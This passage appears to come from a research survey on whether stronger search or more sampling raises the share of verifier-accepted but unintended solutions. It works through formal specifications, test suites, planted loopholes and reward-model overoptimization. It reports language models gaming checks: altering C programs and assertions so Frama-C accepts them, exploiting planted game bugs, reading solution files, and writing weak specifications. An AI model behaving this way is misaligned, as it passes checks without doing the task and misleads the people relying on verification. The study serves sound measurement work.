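The experimenter can cover untested inputs by writing a *reference specification*, a fuller specification withheld from the search, and judging accepted solutions against it. If the specification given to the search is fixed, the experimenter only needs to use a proof checker to check whether each accepted program also meets the reference.

The comparison takes more work when the search writes its own specification, as it does in *VerusEval*. Language models received Rust functions for 762 tasks and had to write a contract for each function along with a proof that the function meets it. This produced 13,716 files. Let P and Q be the precondition and postcondition that the model wrote, and P₀ and Q₀ those of the reference. Verus then tries to prove four implications:

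- P₀ ⇒ P: the model's contract covers every input that the reference covers.
- Q ⇒ Q₀: it allows only outputs that the reference allows.
- P ⇒ P₀: it covers no additional inputs.
- Q₀ ⇒ Q: it allows every output that the reference allows.

If P₀ ⇒ P and Q ⇒ Q₀ both hold, the contract is at least as strong as the reference. If their converses also hold, the two are equivalent. For a function that picks the shortest list from a collection, one model wrote a contract that required the answer to have the minimum length but not to come from the collection. Given the lists [1, 2] and [3], this contract allows the answer [9], so Q ⇒ Q₀ fails, which reveals the missing clause.

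Verus accepted 7,081 files that contained the function in question, but it could prove only 46.8% of their contracts equivalent to the reference. In total, 53.5% of the files received at least one flag from this comparison, test cases, or a check for trivially true contracts.

Verus may fail to prove an implication that is true, so a failed proof does not establish that two contracts differ. The comparison flagged 53.5% of accepted files, but that figure is therefore not the share of unintended solutions. Of the flagged files, 44.7% (24% of all accepted files) had firmer evidence against them, either a specific test case or a proof that the contract was trivial. Counting failed proofs as defects thus more than doubles the estimate. In 42.5% of the flagged files, Verus had proved the model's contract at least as strong as the reference, whereas a loophole would make it weaker.

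Sometimes the reference is wrong. One reference contract, for finding the smallest element of an array, did not require the answer to be in the array. All 11 accepted contracts for that task did, so the comparison flagged all of them. After the researchers repaired the reference, 10 of the 11 were equivalent to it. Wang, Jiang and colleagues reviewed 61 suspicious references and found likely defects in 36. They did not choose the 61 at random, so the proportion of all 762 references that are defective is unknown.

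Correcting a reference after seeing the solutions reintroduces hindsight, but leaving a known error in place is hardly better. A reasonable compromise is to publish the results under both versions of the reference and relabel the solutions at every dose, so that the same standard applies to each point on the curve.

### Impossible tasks and planted loopholes

An experimenter can also design a task with no intended solution, so that any solution found is unintended. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier benchmark, ImpossibleBench, which changes the tests for programming problems so that no legitimate program can pass. A model that passes has exploited or edited the tests. The mathematical equivalent is to ask for proofs of both a claim and its negation.

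Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, apply the same idea to a proof checker. They collected 903 C programs that gave wrong answers when people submitted them to programming contests. A model receives the contest problem and one of these programs, without being told that the program is wrong, and writes a formal specification. Frama-C then checks the program against it. A specification that captures the problem correctly must fail on such a program, so a pass means that the specification was too weak to expose the error or had copied it. The models wrote specifications of both kinds, and more elaborate prompting did not fully prevent this. A failure is harder to interpret, because Frama-C also rejects specifications that are wrong in some other way.

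Labelling every accepted solution to an impossible task as unintended produces almost no false alarms. However, the unintended share of accepted solutions is then uninformative, because it is 100% whenever there are any. One can only plot the fraction of tasks on which the search finds a solution the verifier accepts. This fraction measures how often the search finds a loophole when no intended solution exists, and it may not predict well what the same search does when one is available.

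Researchers can plant a loophole in a task that can still be solved as intended. Roth and colleagues gave language models text-based games to play, along with a simulated file system. In their version of Wordle, the player guesses a five-letter word, and one of the files contains the answer. The game's source code has a deliberate bug that accepts shorter words and fills in the missing letters correctly. Software records every time a model opens the file or exploits the bug. The verifier is the game's own rule for winning.

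Roth and colleagues tested 12 models on 21 games. On average, the models used a planted loophole at least once in 17.2% of runs of three games. The rate was 12.7% for files containing solutions and 34.8% for bugs. A model's rate for one type of loophole did not predict its rate for another. GPT-5.4, for example, never opened a solution file but exploited bugs in 28% of runs.

The software detects these events reliably, but they do not correspond exactly to unintended solutions. A model may open a file without exploiting it, then win the game legitimately or lose. The software also does not record the use of loopholes that nobody planted. The rate depends on the designers too, who can leave the solution file in plain sight, hide it among decoys or encrypt it. Models used the loopholes less when they were harder to reach, and most models used them more as the games became harder. A dose-response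 study with planted loopholes therefore has to hold fixed both the difficulty of the game and the difficulty of reaching the loophole, and even then its results apply only to loopholes like the planted ones.

Tampering is easier to label by design, since comparing syntax trees, as LiveFMBench does, can show whether the search changed code it was supposed to leave alone.

### Reading the specification without the requirement

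An experimenter can also look for loopholes in the specification before any search begins. In claimcheck, a tool by Amster and colleagues, one language model restates the formal specification in plain English without seeing the English requirement. Another compares that restatement with the requirement without seeing the specification. The tool avoids showing one model both texts because a reader who has just seen "sort a list" expects the specification to describe sorting. For the array contract with the indexing error, the restatement described a result containing all elements except the last one, which plainly contradicted the requirement.

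Amster and colleagues tested this on 3,234 pairs of requirements and specifications in Dafny, Lean, Isabelle and Rocq, another proof assistant. They made most of the mismatched pairs by altering one side of a correct pair. A judge could identify these by noticing signs of editing, so they also included 1,029 specifications they had rewritten without changing the meaning.

Each method's score is the average of the percentage of matching pairs it approved and the percentage of mismatched pairs it caught. Claimcheck scored between 87.9% and 93.1%, depending on the language. A single model that saw both texts scored between 79.6% and 84.0%, or up to 88.9% when given a list of harmless rewrites to ignore. When the restating model could see the requirement, claimcheck caught 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points fewer of the mismatched pairs. This resembles hindsight bias, in that knowing what a specification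 is for makes it harder to see what it leaves out.

Claimcheck's advantage may not last, since with a stronger model as the judge, a variant of it was within a point of a single call that included the list. Amster and colleagues also cite an earlier comparison, on Lean statements written by models, in which direct judging did clearly better than this kind of round trip. The test was easy in places, because most of the mismatched pairs in Isabelle and Rocq asserted the opposite of the requirement. Claimcheck labels specifications rather than solutions, so someone still has to check whether the search used the loophole.

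### Human raters

When an intention is hard to state formally, people have to judge the solutions. In the study by Le and colleagues, 35 professional developers compared machine-written patches with fixes by the projects' own programmers. Five developers rated each patch, answering yes, no or "I don't know". All five agreed on 118 of the 189 patches, and a majority agreed on 187.

Raw agreement can be misleading when one answer is much more common than the other. If two raters each call 80% of patches incorrect at random, they still agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

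κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance. If the two raters actually agreed on 90% of the patches, kappa would be 0.22/0.32, or 0.69. Le and colleagues measured an average of 0.691 between pairs of developers, which a common scale describes as substantial agreement.

The researchers who built the repair tools had already labelled the same patches, and 88.8% of their labels matched the panel's majority. Where the labels differed, the researchers were usually more lenient. Of the patches the panel judged incorrect, they approved 10 and were undecided on 9. They rejected only 2 that the panel judged correct. In total, they counted 43 correct patches and the panel counted 35. They had labelled competitors' patches as well as their own, so their leniency need not be favouritism, but it is a good reason to use independent raters.

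Independent raters make mistakes too. Le and colleagues wrote to 11 developers who had voted against the majority on some patch and asked them to look again, without mentioning the disagreement. Eight replied, and five of them changed their answer to the majority's. The panel was also not blind, because the web page showed which patch came from a machine. In a study of how search strength affects the rate of unintended solutions, search strength is the most important thing to hide from raters. They should see solutions from weak and strong searches in random order, with nothing to show which is which.

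A simple choice between correct and incorrect can also hide the very thing a study is trying to measure. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, applied Google's Gemini model to 700 conjectures that an online database of Paul Erdős's problems listed as open. An AI system checked candidate solutions in ordinary mathematical language before human experts evaluated them, so the verifier was a learned scorer and not a proof checker. A news report, *Agent Solves Stubborn Math Problems*, gives the counts:

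| Experts' verdict | Candidate solutions |
|---|---|
| Incorrect | 137 |
| Correct only under an unintended reading of the problem | 50 |
| Correct under the intended reading | 13 |
| Ambiguous problem or solution | 12 |
| Total | 212 |

Of the 63 technically correct solutions, 50 (79%) answered an unintended reading of the problem. Graders who checked only the mathematics would have reported a success rate of 31.5% among the 200 clear cases, compared with 6.5% under the intended readings. A proof checker should have rejected the 137 incorrect solutions, but it would have accepted the 50 unintended ones if someone had formalized the problems in the same unintended way.

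The category for ambiguous cases is useful because it spares graders from forcing a decision. The success rate among the 212 candidates is 6.1% if all 12 ambiguous cases count as failures and 11.8% if they all count as successes, and reporting both figures is more honest than picking one.

Erdős died in 1996, so graders have to infer what he meant by his problems, and hindsight can influence them if they do this only after reading a trivial solution. One safeguard is to have someone who has seen no solutions write a short list of requirements for each task, and have different people apply it. If the list does not mention duplicates, a sorting program that drops them goes into the ambiguous category, however wrong it looks. Model judges could apply such a list more cheaply, but they do not always agree with human raters.

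### Correcting for labelling errors

If a labelling method's error rates are known, one can correct for them. Its *sensitivity* is the fraction of unintended solutions that it labels unintended, and its *specificity* is the fraction of intended solutions that it labels intended. The observed rate combines correct labels and false alarms:

observed = sensitivity × true + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true).

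Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose withheld tests label 12% of accepted solutions unintended, and that they catch half of the unintended solutions (a sensitivity of 0.5) and wrongly flag 2% of the intended ones (a specificity of 0.98). The true rate is then (0.12 − 0.02)/(0.50 − 0.02), or 20.8%. Le and colleagues' results imply a sensitivity of about one third for the two test generators together. At that sensitivity, and with no false alarms, an observed rate of 10% would mean a true rate of about 30%.

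The correction also magnifies uncertainty. If the 12% comes from 500 accepted solutions, its 95% margin of error is about 2.8 points, and the margin on the corrected rate is about 5.9 points. The latter margin assumes that the sensitivity is known exactly. If the sensitivity could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, the corrected rate could range from 26.3% down to 17.2%.

False alarms matter most when unintended solutions are rare. On a benchmark of Dafny contracts where about half the pairs were mismatched, claimcheck caught 94.5% of the mismatches and approved 91.7% of the matching pairs. If only 10% of a set of contracts were wrong, it would flag 16.9% of the set, and 44% of those flags would be false. When the observed rate is lower than the false-alarm rate, the formula that corrects for labelling errors gives a negative number, which is a sign of chance variation or a wrong estimate of the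 specificity.

### How labelling errors bend the curve

A constant labelling error changes the height and steepness of a dose-response curve but cannot turn a rise into a fall. An error that varies with the dose can. A weak search may find crude loopholes, such as returning an empty list, that any extra test exposes. If a stronger search finds subtler ones, the same tests will catch a smaller fraction of them. In this hypothetical example, the specificity is 0.98 throughout:

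| Dose | True unintended share | Sensitivity | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 0.90 | 10.8% |
| Medium | 15% | 0.60 | 10.7% |
| High | 20% | 0.45 | 10.6% |

The true share doubles while the observed share stays flat. Correcting every point with the low-dose sensitivity of 0.90 still misses the increase, because it gives estimates of 10.0%, 9.9% and 9.8%. If the true share had stayed at 10%, the observed share would have fallen to 6.3% at the high dose, and the stronger search would have looked safer.

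Errors in the other direction can create a false rise in the observed share of unintended solutions. A stronger search may find intended solutions that are correct but unfamiliar, and raters may mislabel them as unintended. With a true share of 10% and a sensitivity of 0.90 at every dose, a drop in specificity from 0.98 to 0.90 would raise the observed share from 10.8% to 18%.

In the study by Le and colleagues, developers took slightly longer to judge the patches on which the tool authors and the panel disagreed. This is some evidence that human raters are less reliable on subtle solutions, so a panel reduces the problem without removing it.

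A practical approach is to estimate sensitivity and specificity separately at each dose. A blind panel can regrade a random sample of accepted solutions from every dose, including those initially labelled intended, because the missed cases are among them. In the example above, if the panel made no mistakes, regrading 100 such solutions would find about 1 unintended solution at the low dose and about 12 at the high dose.

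## Should more sampling raise the share of unintended solutions?

Suppose a search draws candidates from a language model one at a time and returns the first one the verifier accepts. In theory, the share of returned solutions that are unintended stays constant on any one task as the number of samples grows, whether the verifier is a proof checker or a test suite. Across a set of tasks, the share can still rise, because the tasks that need many samples may also be the ones where loopholes most outnumber real solutions.

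### One task

Let each sample be an intended solution with probability p and an unintended accepted solution with probability q. The verifier then rejects a sample with probability 1 − p − q. To return an unintended solution on draw i, the search needs i − 1 rejections followed by an unintended solution, which has probability (1 − p − q)^(i−1) · q. Adding this up over n draws gives

P(search returns an unintended solution) = q/(p + q) × [1 − (1 − p − q)ⁿ].

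The part in brackets is the probability that the search finds any accepted solution. Dividing by it leaves the unintended share, q/(p + q), which does not contain n.

Suppose 30% of the programs a model writes for the loose sorting contract are real sorts and 1% return the empty list. The unintended share is 0.01/0.31, or 3.2%, whether the search draws one sample or a million. Iyengar (2026) proves the counterpart for correct solutions in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*. The result also holds if the search collects every accepted candidate and picks one at random.

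The samples have to be independent and come from the same distribution. A repair loop that shows the model the verifier's error messages breaks this condition, and so does a search that raises the temperature after each failure.

### Hard tasks enter late

If we add a harder task on which the model finds the intended solution with probability 0.001 and an unintended one with probability 0.01, the unintended share on that task is 0.01/0.011, or 91%, again for any number of samples. But a single sample yields an accepted solution 1.1% of the time, compared with 31% on the easy task.

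Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of easy and hard tasks. With one sample per task, 97% of the search's accepted solutions come from easy tasks, and about 6% of all accepted solutions are unintended. With 100 samples, the search passes nearly all the easy tasks and 67% of the hard ones, so the unintended share rises to 38%. As the number of samples grows further, the search eventually passes every task, and the share approaches 47%, the average of 3.2% for easy tasks and 91% for hard ones. Users of the search therefore get a larger share of unintended solutions, even though an accepted solution to any given task is no more likely to be unintended.

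In general, let A be the probability that the search passes a given task with n samples, and w that task's value of q/(p + q). The overall share is

Σ A·w / Σ A,

where the sums run over the tasks. The values of w are fixed, and sampling changes only the weights. If tasks with lower acceptance rates always have higher values of w, every extra sample raises the share. How far it rises depends on the mix of tasks. With nine easy tasks for every hard one, it goes from 3.6% to only 12%.

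The share can also fall. Suppose one task has an easily found loophole (p = 0.05, q = 0.25) and another is hard but has no loophole (p = 0.01, q = 0). The unintended share is then 81% with one sample, 51% with 100, and 42% in the limit. Theory alone therefore cannot determine whether the share rises or falls, because that depends on whether the tasks that pass late have more or fewer loopholes relative to real solutions.

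To check whether the mix of tasks explains an observed rise, a researcher can estimate w for each task and average the estimates with the same task weights at every dose. If that average still rises by more than chance would explain, either the samples are not independent draws from one distribution or the labels have changed.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, built a similar model for programs that must pass a test suite. They set its parameters from the performance of a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, on HumanEval. The language model writes a correct program 87% of the time on easy tasks, which make up 58% of tasks, and 13% of the time on hard ones. The tests accept a quarter of the wrong programs. With these values, the unintended share rises from 16% with one sample to 28% with ten.

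Each rejection is evidence that the task is hard. In this model, the first rejection raises that probability from 42% to 83%. The chance that a passing program is wrong rises from 16% on the first attempt to 42% on the second. If the first two attempts fail, the third is more likely to produce an unintended solution (21%) than an intended one (15%). Extra samples never improve the ratio of intended to unintended solutions on any one task, which is why Stroebl and colleagues conclude that there is a limit to what resampling with imperfect tests can achieve.

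### Pass@k inflation measures something else

Many studies report pass@k before and after removing unintended solutions, and treat the relative drop as the damage. This is *pass@k inflation*. It resembles the unintended share but answers a different question. The unintended share concerns the one solution that the search returns, whereas rescored pass@k gives credit if any of the k candidates is intended. On a single task, the drop in pass@k is the probability that the k candidates include an unintended solution and no intended one:

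(1 − p)^k − (1 − p − q)^k.

For small k this grows with k, but eventually an intended solution turns up as well and the drop shrinks to zero. In the two-task example:

| Samples | Easy task passed | Hard task passed | Unintended share | Pass@k inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 1.1% | 6.2% | 6.2% |
| 10 | 98% | 10% | 12% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 100% | 67% | 38% | 34% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 47% | 18% |
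| Limit | 100% | 100% | 47% | 0% |

Pass@k inflation peaks at about 38% near 190 samples. Between 100 and 1,000 samples, it falls from 34% to 18%, while the unintended share rises from 38% to 47%. Two research groups could therefore report opposite trends from the same labeled candidates, depending on which measure they used.

Both quantities can be estimated from one pool of n candidates, of which the verifier accepts c. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* estimates pass@k as 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k). This estimate is unbiased because any k different candidates from the pool are k independent samples. The simpler formula, 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, is too low on average because it is equivalent to drawing with replacement, which can pick the same candidate twice. The unbiased version is still standard, for example in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*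 (2026).

Suppose u of the c accepted candidates are unintended. Replacing c with c − u gives the rescored pass@k. Multiplying the original estimate by u/c gives the probability that a search with k samples returns an unintended solution. In the earlier example of 10 candidates with 2 accepted, if one of the two is unintended, rescoring lowers pass@5 from 0.78 to 0.50. The inflation is therefore 36%, while the unintended share is 50%.

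The unintended share is the better measure for someone who will use whatever the search returns. Zero inflation means only that an intended solution is among the candidates, and the verifier cannot identify which one it is. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) makes the related point that pass@k is useful only to someone whose verifier can certify a correct answer. The drops on HumanEval in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* are also pass@k inflation, so even a clear upward trend in them could reverse with more samples.

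### A proposition about late successes

In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) proved a version of the late-entry effect. They studied how to collect training examples by sampling solutions to mathematics problems and keeping those that pass an imperfect verifier, such as an answer checker that accepts a correct final answer even if the reasoning is flawed. They call an accepted solution a false positive if it is wrong, and therefore unintended.

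Their proposition concerns a problem on which exactly one of N attempts passes. It assumes that:

- the verifier accepts a wrong solution with the same probability ε on every problem;
- the verifier accepts every correct solution;
- before any sampling, the model's probability α of solving the problem is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.

Under these assumptions, the expected probability that the passing solution is a false positive strictly increases with N. This follows because the probability for a given α is (1 − α)ε / (α + (1 − α)ε), which falls as α rises, and α is likely to be lower when a single success took more attempts.

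The expected rate is Nε/(1 + Nε). For ε = 1%, it is 1% when the only attempt passes, 9% for one pass in 10 attempts, 50% for one in 100, and 91% for one in 1,000. This is consistent with the result for a single task, where p and q are known and fixed, because here α is unknown and a long run of failures is evidence about its value.

The proposition describes only the problems that a larger budget adds. With ε = 1% and the same uniform spread of difficulty, the unintended share across all problems rises from 1.0% with one sample to just 3.7% in the limit. The late successes are mostly false, but there are few of them because a uniform spread contains few very hard problems. The rise would be larger on a benchmark with many very hard problems.

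The assumption of a constant error rate is the most likely to fail. Rao and colleagues adopt it for simplicity, and their human ratings show more false positives among later successes. But Iyengar found that the rate at which AI judges accepted wrong answers to graduate-level science questions varied with difficulty (a rank correlation of 0.65). A separate AI judge of software patches was more lenient on easy issues. When a verifier errs more on easy tasks, the early successes contain more unintended solutions than the proposition assumes, so the share of unintended solutions rises less with more sampling and could even fall.

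### Ranking instead of filtering

All of this assumes that the search treats accepted candidates alike. If it ranks them, the number of samples can change the share of unintended solutions even on a single task.

In the easy sorting task, 30% of sampled programs are real sorts and 1% return the empty list. Suppose the search collects every program that the proof checker accepts and keeps the shortest. The empty-list program is always shorter than a real sort, so it is selected whenever it appears among the n samples, which has probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ. Among searches that find an accepted program, the unintended share is 3.2% with one sample, 9.8% with 10, 63% with 100 and almost 100% with 1,000, although the proof checker and the mix of candidates stay the same. A rule that always preferred real sorts would lower the share to 0.4% with 10 samples and almost zero with 100.

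Selection favors errors when the ranking puts them at the top. In Iyengar's analysis, success with a yes/no verifier depends on average precision, the fraction of all accepted answers that are correct. With a score, success when many answers are sampled depends on precision at the top of the score range, which can be higher or lower than the average. In Iyengar's data, choosing the answer with the highest score from a combination of learned scorers was right 86–93% of the time on competition mathematics, compared with about 81% for accepting or rejecting answers with AI judges. On the science questions, choosing the top score was right about 43% of the time, compared with 46–49% for a single call to a judge.

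Majority voting returns the most common answer, so with enough samples it succeeds on every task where the intended answer is the most common. If all the unintended solutions to a task gave the same answer, a vote among accepted candidates would eventually be right on every easy task in the two-task example and wrong on every hard one. The overall share of unintended solutions would be 50%, close to the 47% from taking the first accepted candidate.

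### The overoptimization curves

The best-known measurements of optimization backfiring come from ranking answers with a learned scorer. In 2022, Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter scorer, which they called the gold scorer, as a stand-in for human judgment. They trained smaller scorers, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate it, and then optimized a language model's answers against the imitations. As optimization increased, the gold score of the answers first rose and then fell.

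Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and R the gain in gold score. The formulas that fitted best were

- R = d(α − β·d) for best-of-n sampling;
- R = d(α − β·log d) for reinforcement learning.

Here α and β are fitted constants (this α is not the solving probability above). Roughly, α reflects how useful the imitation is at first and β how quickly it becomes misleading. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. If the peak came at 2 nats, or about 19 samples, the gain would be gone at 8 nats, or about 8,100 samples.

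Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted those for up to 60,000. Larger imitations and more training data both gave better gold scores.

Random error alone would not make the gold score fall. Suppose the imitation's score is the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Selecting for a high imitation score then selects partly for noise, but the expected gold score still rises by Var(gold)/(Var(gold) + Var(noise)) times the rise in the imitation's score. If the variances are equal, the expected gold score rises half as much as the imitation's score at every level of optimization. Gao and colleagues attribute the downturn mainly to answers unlike those the imitation learned from. For example, an imitation might learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

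These curves show average scores, not the share of solutions that are unintended, and they come from learned scorers. They should not be applied to a search that returns the first program to pass a proof checker or test suite. Within a single task, such a search has no ranking of programs to exploit.

In later work on when the rise and fall occurs, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* presents a theorem that, as n grows, the true reward under best-of-n rises steadily, falls steadily, or changes direction exactly once. The paper states the theorem for any bounded, non-negative true reward, which is too general. Suppose the only good answers are those between the 90th and 99th percentiles of the score and those in the top 0.001%. Best-of-n then returns a good answer 9% of the time for n = 1, 56% for n = 10, 1% for n = 1,000 and almost always for n = 1,000,000, so the curve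 turns twice. The theorem does hold if true quality changes direction at most once as the score increases. Without that condition, a decline at moderate n does not rule out a recovery at larger n.

How much sampling helps also depends on how much data the scorer was trained on. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, modelled a scorer trained on M comparisons between pairs of answers. They proved that the best achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where K is the limit on KL divergence. Once K exceeds about log M, further optimization brings no more gain and risks exploiting the scorer's errors. Because the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling grows with log n, the number of samples worth drawing grows at most roughly in proportion to M.

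They tested the dependence on M with scorers trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and up to 8,192 samples per prompt. The formula fitted the peak gains closely, though in some settings log M without the square root fitted about as well. More data helps only a little, since 500 times as many comparisons raises √log M by only 40%.

The pattern also appears without a separate scorer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train a model directly on human preferences. A quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n curve, fitted about equally well, so the exact formula probably matters less than the general rise and fall.

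The fall can be avoided. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) still reports it with ordinary best-of-n, but finds steady improvement as n grows when the scores are given a pessimistic correction. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) describes earlier theoretical work that reached a similar result by replacing best-of-n with a form of rejection sampling, which accepts or rejects candidates instead of always taking the top score. This can help because, in the simple case of a fixed threshold, the learned scorer becomes a yes/no verifier, and the unintended share on each task goes back to q/(p + q) however many samples the search draws. Best-of-n instead behaves like a threshold that rises with every sample, until only the candidates that the scorer rates most highly can win.

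## What have experiments with repeated sampling found?

In theory, more sampling can raise the share of unintended solutions across a benchmark without changing the share on any one task. Several research groups have collected relevant data, mostly with test suites and answer checkers. The experiment closest to formal search used a proof checker, but the unintended solutions counted in it came from tampering rather than weak specifications.

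### Altered C programs

Xu and colleagues gave language models C programs that each contained an assertion, a condition that must hold whenever execution reaches a certain line. A model had to return the program with enough annotations, such as preconditions and loop invariants, for Frama-C to prove the assertion. Their benchmark, LiveFMBench, has 630 programs. The models may have seen the 270 older ones in training, while the other 360 come from a 2025 verification competition and are generally harder. They varied optimizer strength by changing the number of samples, up to 32 per program.

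Because the models returned the whole program, they could change it. Xu and colleagues counted an output as unfaithful if its syntax tree differed from the original's or if any of the original assertions was missing. Software applies this rule identically to every output, so hindsight cannot affect the labels.

The rule flags some edits that do little harm. In one case, a model turned a global variable into a macro, which made no difference to the proof. In another, the original assertion required every element of an array to be zero, and the model's version allowed a 1 at positions beyond about 16 million. The array had fewer than 100,000 elements, so the two assertions were equivalent, but the change saved the model from having to show that. The rule checks only the code and the assertions, so it can also miss problems, such as a precondition that no input can satisfy.

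Nine models answered directly, and six "thinking" models wrote out their reasoning first. Four models appear in both groups, so the 15 entries cover 11 different models. The table gives the average pass@k inflation, which is the relative drop in pass@k once unfaithful outputs no longer count. The last column is the corrected pass@32.

| Models and programs | 1 sample | 5 samples | 32 samples | Corrected pass@32 |
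|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, older programs | 24% | 20% | 17% | 44% |
| Thinking, older programs | 19% | 11% | 4% | 84% |
| Direct, newer programs | 35% | 36% | 39% | 13% |
| Thinking, newer programs | 18% | 16% | 15% | 38% |

Inflation is lower when models find intended solutions to the same tasks for which they find altered ones. Within 32 samples, the thinking models proved the original assertion for 84% of the older programs, so there were few programs where they succeeded only with an altered version. The direct models proved the original assertion for only 13% of the newer programs. As they drew more samples, the direct models succeeded only with an altered version on more and more programs, and the gap between the raw and corrected scores grew from 1.6 to 8.1 percentage points.

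Inflation sets a lower limit on the unintended share. If the samples for a program include an accepted altered version but no accepted faithful one, a search that returns the first accepted candidate must return an altered version. It may also return one when both kinds are present. With a single sample, inflation and the unintended share are equal. For the direct models on the newer programs, the unintended share therefore rose from 35% with one sample to at least 39% with 32. In the other three groups the lower limit fell, so the unintended share could have risen or fallen.

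The 39% average also combines opposite trends. Among the nine direct models on the newer programs, inflation rose between 1 and 32 samples for four and fell for five. It rose from 34% to 42% for Kimi-K2 and from 38% to 49% for DeepSeek-V3-0324. It also rose from 22% to 27% for DeepSeek-R1, a thinking model. Because inflation is a lower limit on the unintended share, that share must have risen at least as much for these models in this data. The size of the rise is uncertain because the counts are small. At 32 samples, DeepSeek-V3-0324 passed only 35 of the 360 programs, and the check rejected 17 of those passes.

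These rises could come entirely from harder programs entering at higher doses. Xu and colleagues could check this by giving each program the same weight at every dose, since they have 32 outputs per program from each model.

All these figures describe a search in which nobody locked the specification.

### Thinking before answering

Thinking is another kind of dose, since it spends more computation on each attempt instead of adding attempts. For the four models that Xu and colleagues ran both ways, this is how the percentage of unfaithful outputs changed when they switched thinking on:

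| Model | Older programs | Newer programs |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | 21.1% → 22.6% | 30.2% → 34.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 37.1% → 31.9% | 48.9% → 46.6% |
| GLM-4.6 | 12.0% → 17.9% | 20.1% → 30.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 45.6% → 22.3% | 72.8% → 17.8% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that thinking models are more faithful. The group averages support this, but two of the four models altered programs more often with thinking on, and GLM-4.6's alteration rate on the newer programs rose by half.

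These percentages include outputs that Frama-C rejected, so they are not unintended shares. Among GLM-4.6's accepted outputs on the newer programs, the share that altered the program fell from 13% without thinking to 12% with it, because thinking also produced many more genuine proofs. For DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, the share fell from 29% to 15%, even though the model altered more programs overall.

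The two measures can also differ widely. On the newer programs, 34% of Llama 3.3 70B's outputs were altered versions, compared with 93% of the outputs that Frama-C accepted. The model proved an original assertion in only about one attempt in 400, so few unaltered outputs could be accepted. How often a model tampers is therefore a poor guide to what a search will return.

### Mathematics answers that took more attempts

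Rao and colleagues tested their proposition about late successes by having people read the solutions. They sampled up to eight responses to each mathematics problem from Qwen3-8B, a small language model, and the verifier compared each final answer with an answer key. They sorted the problems by the number of attempts needed.

The first group contains problems on which one of the first two responses passed and the other failed. In the second group, the first two responses failed and at least one of the next two passed. In the third, the first four failed and at least one of the next four passed. Three mathematicians with doctorates read 100 accepted responses from each group without knowing which group a response came from. Two language models judged 1,000 responses from each group. The table gives the percentage of accepted responses that each judged to be false positives.

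| Judge | 2 attempts | 3–4 attempts | 5–8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematicians | 28% | 35% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 11.8% | 18.4% | 24.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 6.7% | 9.5% | 12.6% |

With 100 responses per group, the 21-point gap between the first and last groups has a margin of error of about 13 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it, but could explain the 7-point gap between the first two groups. Only one mathematician read each response, so there is no way to check how often two mathematicians would have agreed.

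The model judges missed roughly half or more of the false positives, and the weaker one missed about three quarters. But they missed a similar fraction in every group, so in this case their figures are far too low but rise in much the same proportion as the human ones.

The results also fit the proposition fairly well. Its expected false-positive rate is Nε/(1 + Nε), where ε is the fraction of wrong solutions that the verifier accepts. If ε is about 19%, the expected rate is 28% at N = 2, 37–44% for one pass in three or four attempts, and 49–61% for one pass in five to eight. The observed 35% is just below the first of these ranges, and the observed 49% is at the bottom of the second. Some problems had more than one pass, which would lower the rate.

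All the responses counted in the ε of 19% had the right final answer according to the key, so most of the false positives must be right answers with reasoning that does not support them. In one example, the problem asks for the reciprocal of the decimal part of √2, which is √2 + 1. A Llama model calculated 2.42, continued with several steps of disconnected words, and then gave the final answer as 2.414. This is an unintended solution only if the author wanted valid reasoning as well as the right number.

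The 28% is not the rate for a search with two samples, because the groups leave out every problem that Qwen3-8B solved on both of its first two attempts. Those are the easiest problems and probably have the fewest false positives. Each group also contains different problems, so the table compares easy problems with hard ones and does not measure the effect of extra samples on any one problem.

A separate experiment comes closer to isolating that effect. Rao and colleagues replaced the correct answer with 0 for 20% of their training problems, so only a wrong answer could pass on nearly all of these problems. A search with two samples per problem found a response that matched the false answer on 4.3% of them, and a search with 16 samples did so on 28.1%. They describe sampling on this scale as an "adversarial miner", but the larger search found more matches because it had more chances, not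 because it got better at finding errors in the key. If each response has a 2.2% chance of matching the false answer, two responses give 4.3% and 16 give 30%, close to the measured 28.1%. The comparison is rough because the two measured figures come from separate training runs.

Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) found a similar pattern in an earlier hand check, reported in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*. They estimated that 8% of correct answers from a single attempt rested on flawed reasoning, compared with about 30% of correct answers to problems where only one of 256 attempts was correct.

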